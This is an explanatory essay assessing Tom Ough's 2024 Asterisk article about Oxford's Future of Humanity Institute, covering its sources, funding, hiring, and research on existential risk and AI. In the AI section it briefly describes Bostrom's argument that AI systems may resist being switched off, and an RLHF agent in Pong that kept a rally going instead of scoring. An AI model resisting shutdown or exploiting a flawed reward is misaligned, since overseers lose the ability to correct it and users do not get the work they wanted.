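# Tom Ough's 2024 Asterisk Article on the Future of Humanity Institute

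## The article, the institute and the sources

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its members came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and studied what FHI called on its website "big-picture questions for human civilization": what could destroy humanity, what advanced AI might do, whether people should use technology to enhance themselves, why nobody has found alien civilisations, and how to reason about such questions with little evidence. The Faculty employed the staff and administered their grants.

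Much of FHI's work concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed half the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might be, even if everyone survived. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. AI governance is the study of the rules and institutions that should guide how people build and use AI. It would still be needed if engineers solved alignment, because somebody would have to make sure that developers used the solution.

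Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, co-founded the movement, which first focused on poverty in the developing world. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, became prominent in the movement later. The usual argument for longtermism starts from the premise that the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive now. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI almost from the start, sets out this premise in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). If future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, preventing extinction looks like an unusually good use of effort.

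### The article and its publisher

In November 2024 the journalist Tom Ough told FHI's story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in the eighth issue of the magazine Asterisk. In his account, Bostrom gathers a few unconventional thinkers and shields them from teaching and the pressure to publish in journals. They study subjects that other academics avoid, and one of these, the danger from AI far more capable than people, makes them famous when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* becomes a bestseller in 2014. Donors give generously and the group grows, but its relations with the Faculty worsen. From 2020 limits on hiring and fundraising (the freeze) weaken the institute. A racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 becomes public in 2023, and the university closes FHI in 2024. By then its ideas and former staff have spread well beyond Oxford.

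Asterisk has roots in the circles Ough describes. Its editor, Clara Collier, announced it in *Introducing Asterisk* (2022) as a magazine "of ideas from in and around Effective Altruism". Its first fiscal sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that later shared a building with FHI. On the magazine's *About* page, the editors now describe it as "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area". Its publisher is a nonprofit called Obelus, Inc., and its funding comes from donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving.

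Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Asterisk from the beginning and was also FHI's largest funder. In January 2022 it recommended $730,000 to launch the magazine, and the next year it recommended a further $937,231 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). A third grant of $1,134,769 followed in May 2024, six months before Ough's article came out, bringing the total to about $2.8 million (Open Philanthropy, *Obelus — Asterisk*, 2024).

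Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both FHI and Asterisk. The magazine's editors claim full editorial independence and promise to disclose their relationship with funders in any story that mentions them, though this promise is on the magazine's current page and may be newer than the article. Ough mentions Open Philanthropy as FHI's biggest donor and as the body that asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, but neither his text nor his thirteen notes disclose that it also funded the magazine. It would not be fair to infer from this that anyone pressured Ough, who includes a good deal that FHI's supporters cannot have liked.

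### Whose testimony it is

Seven former members of FHI spoke to Ough under their own names. They saw different stretches of its life.

| Person | Work at FHI | Time there |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Founder and director | 2005 to 2024 |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher | 2006 to 2024 |
| Niel Bowerman | Assistant director | 2015 to 2017 |
| Tanya Singh | Senior operations roles; at times Bostrom's executive assistant | 2017 to June 2022 |
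| Jan Kulveit | Researcher; led a COVID-19 forecasting project | 2018 to 2023 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Mathematician; led the Research Scholars Programme | Until August 2021 |
| Lewis Hammond | AI researcher | 2019 to 2024 |

When each source worked at FHI affects what they could describe firsthand. Bowerman explains most clearly why the Faculty and FHI valued different things, but he left three years before the freeze. Singh had left by the time of the email affair. Only Hammond describes the last weeks in the office firsthand, since Bostrom was abroad.

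Ough quotes the writing of two other former members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an early administrator who later became the first executive director of a sister institute at Cambridge, makes the sharpest criticism of how FHI treated the university. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, lists the ideas that came out of FHI.

Ough also quotes people anonymously, describing them as a former colleague of Bostrom's, an FHI alumnus, a former member of FHI staff, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a don from another Oxford department. The first three descriptions could all refer to one person. Only the don appears to be outside both FHI and effective altruism, and is the closest the article comes to an outside witness on the Faculty's opinion of FHI. The don's account is second-hand, stating that "the impression I got" was that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for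 it".

The article has no on-the-record comment from the Faculty. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment. Ough sent the university detailed questions, and it replied with the general statement it had already issued on the closure.

Former staff in different jobs are good witnesses to their own beliefs and to what they saw, such as how the office ran, how long a grant took to arrive, and what officials told them and when. They are much weaker witnesses to why the Faculty acted as it did. All seven former staff members whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle FHI's work. They could all be right, but their agreement adds little to one person's opinion, because they shared an office, a mission and a grievance, and drew the same inference from the same delays. None of them reports having been present when the Faculty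 decided.

Remarks that go against the speaker's own side deserve more weight. Cotton-Barratt's criticism of Bostrom's management is the best documented of these, because Ough read the August 2021 resignation letter in which Cotton-Barratt made it. The letter was written at the time, so it is better evidence than a recollection from 2024, and it is the only internal FHI document that Ough describes having read. Ough also quotes a university representative's message to Bostrom clearing him after the email affair, but doesn't explain how he obtained it.

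Some of the evidence is weaker than Ough makes it seem. Bostrom told Ough the reason the university had privately given him for closing FHI, and Ough adds that Oxford "has not contradicted this account". But Oxford had replied to all questions with one prepared statement, so its failure to contradict Bostrom doesn't show that it agrees with him.

### Records to check it against

The fullest of these is Sandberg's history, generally known as the Final Report, which was published with the news of the closure. Oxford's research archive, in the record for Future of Humanity Institute (2024), describes it as an oral history and research summary, deposited on 12 April 2024, four days before the institute closed. Sandberg warns in the preamble that "it will not be unbiased, nor complete". The report is strongest on grant totals, dates, publications and conferences, which a reader can check. It has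 more than 150 footnotes, many of them to archived web pages. In a section on failures, Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. The report's account of the Faculty's conduct is the view of one party.

The Final Report is not an independent check on Ough, either. Sandberg is one of his main interviewees, and Ough also quotes from the report, so where the two accounts agree, both may rely on a single witness. For example, Ough relates that FHI staff used "the Oxford" as a joke unit of bureaucratic effort, equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account. Sandberg tells the same story and credits an unnamed administrator. In the comments under Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the Final Report, Carrick Flynn wrote that he was that administrator. All three accounts therefore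 trace back to one person's experience, though he is a named source.

That forum thread opened on 17 April 2024, the day after the closure, and is useful because former colleagues disagree in it under their own names. Flynn wrote that FHI died because Oxford killed it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the Faculty for four years, replied that the breakdown was not one-sided, at least in his time, and that the problems could have been fixed early on. His account is more credible because he gave it to readers who were mostly sympathetic to FHI. His experience predates the freeze, so he is a better guide to how the trouble began than to how it ended.

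Press reports give less detail about the institute's inner workings but come from people with less at stake. Ough relies partly on Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 profile in the New Yorker for Bostrom's youth and the look of the office. The Guardian covered the closure on 19 April 2024, under a headline about an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Musk had made a single donation to FHI, and Ough later complained in print that the paper was making as much of it as possible.

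### What changed in the book

The complaint is in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the eighth chapter of Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. The chapter is a revised and longer version of the article. Its most important additions are two people who assess FHI's research from some distance, Carla Cremer, a former research scholar turned critic, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose verdict is more mixed. The chapter also adds an academic "with links to the Faculty of Philosophy", again anonymous, who sympathises with FHI, but as in the article, nobody speaks for the Faculty.

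Ough also discloses in the book chapter that he visited FHI around 2015. He quotes a "breathless young newspaper reporter" who compared it to the School of Athens in an IT support office, and a footnote identifies the reporter as "Me." The article doesn't mention this visit. It describes the homemade keyboards and the Nerf gun pellets lodged in the furniture straight after Khatchadourian's description of the office, so a reader would naturally take them for Khatchadourian's observations, but at least some of them may be Ough's own. This makes the physical description better evidence than it looked, and it also means that Ough was already fond of the place when he came to the story.

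The book chapter corrects at least one error in the article, which says that in 2001 Bostrom published his argument that we might be living in a computer simulation. The chapter gives 2003, the date of the journal issue. Ough is also more careful in smaller ways. The article states as fact that Bostrom once did stand-up comedy, which the book calls an office legend. In a footnote, Ough now admits that the story of Bostrom winning over James Martin at a donors' dinner is a second-hand anecdote, since Martin has died and Bostrom cannot remember which dinner was which. By the end of the chapter, however, he refers to the dinner as something that happened. The chapter also has 35 endnotes giving sources, while the article's notes are mostly asides.

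The corrections introduced new errors. Ough now writes that a critic found Bostrom's 1996 email "seventeen years later", but it was about twenty-six years later. Two endnotes, one for a doctoral thesis on transhumanism and one for a quotation about an AI that makes paperclips, mistakenly point to the simulation paper.

One discrepancy is more troubling because it is in a quotation. In the article, the former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism says that the university had "a weird beef that seemed to be motivated by personal grudges". In the book, the quotation is "a weird beef that has to be motivated by a personal grudge". The book's version is closer to an accusation than the article's, which gives an impression. The change is unexplained in both, though perhaps an editor tidied one of them. Either way, it would be unwise to rely much on the exact wording of Ough's anonymous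 quotations, particularly those about motives.

The article seems to have drawn no detailed public reply from the university or anyone else. FHI's former members evidently think well of it, since the institute's website links to both versions and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own site with Ough's permission.

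## How the institute chose, paid and protected its researchers

Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his staff as jewels and wanted to build an organisation around them that let them work with as few distractions as possible. Doing that inside a university required money with few conditions attached, and FHI had little such money in its first decade.

### From Martin's gift to Open Philanthropy

James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for FHI's first three years. Bostrom had learned of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and took his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but he told Ough that there was no single turning point. FHI needed a donor like Martin. Sandberg points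 out that academic funders look for prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and FHI began with none of these.

Martin's money reached FHI through the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university. Sandberg lists the main sums in the Final Report.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | 2006 to 2012 | Founding grant and extensions |
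| Oxford Martin School | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor | 2012 to 2014 | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013 to 2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Donations |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk | $1.8m | 2015 | Grants to FHI researchers |
| European Research Council | €2m | By 2017 | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
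| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3m | 2018 | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |

Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 attributes 60% to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors, for a total of about £4.4 million. It omits the Future of Life Institute and European Research Council awards, which bring the total to about £7 million at rough exchange rates. The 2018 award was worth nearly twice that, and up to three times the total in the breakdown.

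The £13.3 million was a ceiling, though. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists the amount committed as $12,250,810, or somewhat over £9 million, with the remainder conditional on successful hiring. Those terms suited an institute that expected to keep growing, but they became a serious problem once the freeze began.

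Before Open Philanthropy's grants, funding determined much of what FHI studied. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. Staff wrote the reports they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions that interested them more. Amlin funded work on whether insurers were exposing themselves to a shared failure by all relying on the same few models of catastrophes. Sandberg thinks this work was useful but not a natural fit. He also quotes an online comment from someone inside FHI, which said that without unrestricted donations, the institute had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to satisfy them, and that this work might then put off private donors.

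The 2017 grant eased this. Open Philanthropy explains in *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) that FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year, and that most of its income came from academic grants that were hard to predict. FHI planned to add £1 million of the new money to its reserves of about £327,000 and spend the rest on junior staff. With more than a year's costs in reserve, it could hire without waiting for the result of a grant application and keep researchers on between grants.

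Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's support as unrestricted, which is true of the 2017 grant but only partly true of the 2018 award. The funder tied that award to advanced AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future). FHI already wanted to work on all of these, so the restriction probably made little difference. The bigger change was that FHI now depended mainly on a funder that shared its outlook, whereas Amlin's questions, though a distraction, had come from outside. In a personal reflection that Pablo quotes in the forum thread, Sandberg suggests that FHI's shared picture of the world may have needed more constant challenge.

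### Generalists on short contracts

Bostrom wanted generalists, and told Ough that he looked above all for brainpower, and then for willingness to work in areas that had no settled method yet. But faculty members from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels, and in the early years this favoured candidates whose work would make sense to conventional academics. Sandberg adds that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and that demands for conventional credentials stopped it from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

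Researchers got contracts of two or three years. Sandberg says the university makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI could risk hiring an unusual candidate only if the job would end on its own. He tentatively estimates that FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. He thinks the uncertainty also discouraged careerists and left people who truly loved the work.

In the thread on Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected to the short contracts. He wrote that they can make sense for untested junior researchers but also shut out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never leave a tenured post for a temporary one. He didn't think that avoiding this risk made them careerists. Another commenter, ClimateDoc, thought the contracts probably harmed people's mental health, and that a future institute might do better to set up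 outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

Sandberg's evidence can't settle this, because nobody at FHI could count the good people who never applied. He did see some people flourish, and Toby Ord and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler stayed until the end.

By 2018 FHI had money for more staff but found many applicants too absorbed in narrow topics, so it began to train its own. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, paid early-career researchers a salary for two years while they worked out what was worth doing. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* describes an application form on which applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then sketched two of the projects, including their biggest concerns about each. Successful applicants did not have to pursue any of these projects.

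Nine of about 150 applicants started the programme in its first year, and ten of about 250 in its second. One selector recalled that just under half of those chosen had been unknown to everyone on the committee. Open Philanthropy kept funding the programme. It recommended another £1,298,023 for scholars in May 2020, and its list of grants includes one of $3,121,861 in 2021.

Scholars could take on six-week projects under a supervisor. They met an adviser every fortnight and chose their own board to review their progress each quarter, but they spent most of their time as they liked. *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020), compiled by the programme's project manager, collects comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars. Many valued the freedom, but several also struggled with it. One scholar, trained in mathematics, said that a supervisor there had supplied the theorem to aim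 at, and that one could at least tell whether a proof was valid. At FHI this scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether the work was going well. Another missed having senior colleagues who knew the subject, as one would expect if Chappell is right about whom short contracts keep away. These complaints are fairly good evidence, since the project manager published them while recruiting the next group.

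When a reader asked how the programme might turn out to have had no impact, Cotton-Barratt (2020) replied in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that scholars might have achieved more elsewhere, perhaps because normal academic pressures are "surprisingly helpful motivationally". His team was comparing scholars with people who had narrowly missed joining, but did not plan to publish the results because the numbers were small and it wanted to protect people's privacy. The public can see only where scholars went next. Ten left in autumn 2020, and the eight who disclosed their plans in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* included one starting a postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics at Oxford and another joining a research centre on emerging technology. These are good jobs, but people who had beaten odds of about twenty to one to join the programme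 might well have found good jobs without it.

### Freedom from teaching and interruption

FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Its researchers never had to teach. They were under strong pressure to publish in journals at first, when FHI had to satisfy academic funders, but this pressure weakened as its money grew. FHI held very few planning meetings, and most of its meetings were for presenting research or arguing about it.

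Researchers did much of their arguing in a room lined with whiteboards at Littlegate House, FHI's office until the pandemic. They worked out ideas in front of one another and left the more interesting notes up for days or weeks. Sandberg told Ough that he often didn't reach his desk in the morning, and would stand in a dripping raincoat while a colleague enthusiastically explained something.

Hardly anyone interrupted Bostrom. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and even Tanya Singh, who was at times his assistant, recalled knocking on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Another staff member remembered a group walking into the whiteboard room, finding Bostrom deep in thought, and quietly leaving.

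Junior researchers had plenty of conversation but little direction. Open Philanthropy noticed this in 2017 and thought they might choose better projects, or carry them out better, with more senior guidance. It also believed that a substantial share of FHI's most influential work was Bostrom's own. Since he already had funding and gave others relatively little guidance, each further pound might achieve less than the one before. The funder added that his choice to guide others so little was deliberate and not necessarily unreasonable.

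Open Philanthropy's account is stronger evidence than the recollections Ough gathered seven years later. Open Philanthropy was explaining why it had supported FHI, so it had little reason to invent faults, and FHI staff reviewed the text before publication. Three years after that account, some of the scholars were still asking for more guidance, even though their programme included advisers.

### The people who did the paperwork

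FHI's operations staff did the administration, for salaries that Oxford's pay rules kept low. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who started as an unpaid intern, doing chores such as replacing the paper in the coffee machine, and then became a junior administrator when he could have joined a leading Manhattan law firm. In a statement in the Final Report, Bostrom gives the man's first name, Carrick, and praises the administrators' "heroic efforts". He singles out Singh for working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end.

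The Yale graduate was Carrick Flynn, who was less comfortable with the praise. In the forum thread he confirmed Singh's hours, because he had been there, and wrote that "No one should work this hard." He said the sacrifices that operations staff made later had "terrible consequences" for their health and family lives and sometimes for their careers, and he blamed Oxford for the workload. He was grateful to them for keeping FHI alive until its ideas had spread, but he didn't want anyone to follow their example.

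Ó hÉigeartaigh, the early administrator, agreed with Flynn about the overwork but put more of the blame on FHI. He wrote that in his time the institute praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed an arrangement that plainly didn't work. This was one of the reasons he left. He added that the Faculty was not the only source of the administrative load.

Both could be right about their own years, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's account raises a problem with how FHI worked. If an institute gives little weight to planning and process, its administrators have to compensate with their own time. In his tribute, Bostrom contrasts the quality of his staff with that of typical university administrators, but he doesn't address whether FHI could have needed less heroism from them. Money was not the only obstacle. Open Philanthropy's records include a $400,000 grant for FHI's administrative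 and operational costs, paid through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK rather than the university.

### Growth, and whether anyone could copy it

Sandberg accepts some of this criticism. He writes that an informal structure works only up to a certain size, and that a growing organisation has to replace it gradually without becoming rigid or failing to delegate. He thinks FHI "somewhat failed" at this. Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, was harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom's leadership was autocratic, and that his stubbornness might be good in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage.

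FHI also had no agreed account of how its work was supposed to improve the world. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2020 that it had even less of one than his own programme did. He guessed that Bostrom, like him, worried that a written version would be cruder than the judgement behind it. That worry is reasonable for a director and three colleagues who talk every day, but it is much harder to see how 40 people could follow Bostrom's unwritten judgement when he rarely answered his door.

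Admirers of FHI disagree about whether it could be replicated. Sandberg told Ough that the world would probably make better progress with more places like it. But in the Final Report, he quotes an unnamed member who thought that FHI had depended on rare people and a particular culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would be running a cargo cult that lacked whatever had made FHI work.

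This is partly right, but it underrates the short contracts, which were part of the institute's structure. If FHI offered extensions to only about 30% of its recruits, it probably wasn't very good at recognising the right people in advance, and used the contracts to find them. Some of the others may have left before FHI decided whether to offer them an extension. A successor would need either to be better at choosing researchers or to have its own way of letting them go, and then it would have to answer Chappell's objection.

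Within weeks of the closure, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, asked in *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* (2024) who would join or fund a "spiritual successor" to FHI. Lightcone would house it, so it would be free of Oxford's rules but would also lose Oxford's name. One commenter supported the aim but was wary of copying FHI too closely, because circumstances had changed since 2005 and the new institute couldn't rely on Bostrom's taste in research questions. The commenter thought its founders would do better to work out what was needed now. Sandberg similarly advises imitators to decide which topics matter most and keep both the research and the administration centred on them.

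## The research on existential risk and AI, and how it is judged

FHI changed its research topics several times in 19 years. Sandberg describes a regular pattern in which the institute found a neglected topic, grew it in "the sheltered FHI greenhouse" until progress was clearly possible, drew in other researchers, then left it to them and started on the next one.

FHI first worked on the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom and Ord devised a "reversal test" in which people who thought it would be bad to make humans more intelligent were asked whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is best, and may simply prefer what they are used to. By about 2010 the academic debate had settled into a few fixed positions, and FHI had decided that enhancement mattered less in the near future than global catastrophes and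 AI. This fits the greenhouse story only loosely, because FHI dropped enhancement mainly to work on things it thought more important.

### Existential risk and FHI's vocabulary

Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before FHI existed, although the article's subtitle credits FHI with having "brought us the concept of existential risk". Sandberg makes a similar mistake when he lists existential risk and astronomical waste among the concepts "originally invented at FHI". He also describes the 2003 paper on astronomical waste as pre-FHI.

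FHI turned Bostrom's idea into a field. It held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, the year Bostrom co-edited a book on them, and in 2020 Ord brought the subject to a wide audience in *The Precipice*. Between those years, its researchers looked for ways to reason about disasters that had never happened. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall, for example, estimated an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards drive humans extinct. Humans have been around for a long time, which would be unlikely if asteroids and volcanoes often wiped out species like ours. But survivors can only look back on a history in which they survived, so FHI's researchers also studied how to correct for that bias. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall concluded that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones.

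Ough relies on Fin Moorhouse for a list of the ideas that FHI's staff at least helped to produce. It includes these four:

- An information hazard is true information that can do harm, such as a method for making a pathogen.
- Existential hope is the possibility that the future turns out much better than expected.
- The unilateralist's curse affects groups in which any one member can act for everybody. Suppose that ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous result is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though every laboratory means well and is usually right.
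- The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens in such a large universe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that scientists are so uncertain about how easily life and intelligence arise that an almost empty universe is quite likely, even on optimistic assumptions. The silence is then not very surprising.

The list shows that FHI was good at coining terms that many people now use. But Moorhouse is a former member, and a term's popularity is weak evidence that the idea behind it is right. The unilateralist's curse is the least doubtful of the four ideas because it rests on simple probability.

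### Astronomical waste

Ough uses Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* to explain why FHI found Oxford's delays so hard to bear. The paper estimates what humanity loses by settling the universe later than it could. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, or 10⁵⁵ in total. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

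Many readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. With 10¹⁰ people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

Ough stops roughly here, with the thought that inefficiency could seem "a profound wrong", which looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom goes on to conclude that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and human decisions might speed up or delay settlement by years or decades, while extinction would lose everything. By his reasoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

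Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the universe stays usable for T years, each settled year is equally valuable, and humanity has a probability p of surviving to settle it, the expected value is p × T. Raising p by 0.01 but delaying settlement by d years changes the expected value to (p + 0.01) × (T − d). The two values are equal when d = 0.01T / (p + 0.01). If T is a billion years, the break-even delay is 10 million years when p is 0.99 and almost 20 million when p is 0.5.

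By this arithmetic, the months that Oxford might take to process a grant would hardly matter if they only delayed space settlement. They could matter a great deal if the grant paid for safety work that had to be ready before a dangerous technology arrived, which is a better reason for impatience than the one in the article. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit making a similar point about the stalled Covid forecasting project. Kulveit worried that universities would also process grants too slowly for other risks that FHI studied.

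Bostrom's conclusion depends on two ethical assumptions, that a life counts for as much when there are vast numbers of others and that good things don't count for much less because they come later. He also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For this person, extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives of 2003, which is terrible but comparable with poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, this utilitarian has a reason to hurry after all, and must balance speed against safety.

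Another difficulty is that a big enough prize can make almost any long shot look worthwhile. Bostrom later wrote about this problem under the name "Pascal's mugging", and Sandberg accepts that it bears on whether studying exotic risks is rational. Most people who now cite *Astronomical Waste* have kept its point about safety. According to the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry, they usually use the phrase for the loss from never settling the universe, or settling it badly, rather than the loss from delay.

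### From a chapter on AI to a new field

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks. The chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest, and it became *Superintelligence* in 2014. An early manuscript circulated at FHI's January 2011 conference, where one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind. FHI's interests shifted toward AI too, and it hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

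Bostrom's case rests largely on two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. Bostrom illustrates both with the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Its goal is trivial and it doesn't hate people, but it could use their atoms as raw material.

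There was dissent inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that many tasks don't need a single agent with goals of its own, and that a collection of specialised AI services could deliver most of the benefits with less danger.

FHI also studied competition between AI developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a winner-takes-all race and found that it could lead teams to choose speed over caution. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up an AI governance programme, which became its largest team. Its members studied China's AI capabilities and proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would share extreme profits widely. The programme left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. It is the best example of FHI developing a field and then letting it go, but according to Sandberg it left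 to escape the Faculty's restrictions, so FHI might otherwise have kept it for longer.

### Checking the article's claims about AI

Ough writes that FHI's researchers were among the first to do empirical work on AI alignment. He also mentions a training method, a test of truthfulness and the organisation AI Impacts. FHI receives less credit in the original papers and in AI Impacts' account of itself than in his article.

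The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. This is easy for an arcade game with a score and hard for a task like cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people's choices define the reward:

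1. The program tries things, and a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.
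4. The program trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

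None of the six researchers gave FHI as their affiliation. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Leike had held a six-month fellowship at FHI, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, and an interview from his DeepMind years, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, describes him as still an FHI research associate. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, says he worked on human feedback at DeepMind for four years. FHI's Owain Evans read drafts of the paper, which cites *Superintelligence*, among other works, for the concern behind it. The six researchers acknowledged that they followed the basic approach of earlier researchers and that their own advance was to make it work on much harder tasks.

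Ough is therefore right that Leike helped to create the method after his time at FHI, but the method is poor evidence of empirical work by FHI. In the book, Ough adds, without giving a source, that Christiano had also spent time at FHI. A better example would have been *Trial without Error* (2017), in which Evans and others studied how a human overseer could make reinforcement learning safer. Sandberg lists it among FHI's own research.

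The truthfulness test has a stronger link to FHI. Ough writes that Evans created it with two research scholars. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) lists Stephanie Lin and Evans at the University of Oxford, but Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. The three wrote 817 questions that tempt people into common mistakes, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested candidate questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, threw out those it reliably got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

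An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by always replying "No comment". The researchers therefore also measured whether answers were informative.

| | Best model (GPT-3) | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 58% | 94% |
| Truthful and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

The larger models were usually less truthful than the smaller ones. The smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about the mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at imitating text from the web, including its mistakes. The human score is only a rough benchmark because it comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions.

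These results describe models from 2021 and earlier. The finding about size may not hold for today's models, whose developers also use other training methods. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. A high score in 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of truthfulness than it was in 2021.

Ough writes that Katja Grace, "with Evans and others", began the project that became AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. But AI Impacts says on its website that Grace and Christiano started it in 2014, out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes, that it was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and that FHI was one of several funders. The AI Impacts wiki lists the same two founders. Ough may have been thinking of a survey that Grace and Evans later ran together.

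That survey was partly FHI's work, and FHI had experience with such surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had polled four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching a high human level. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. On average, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

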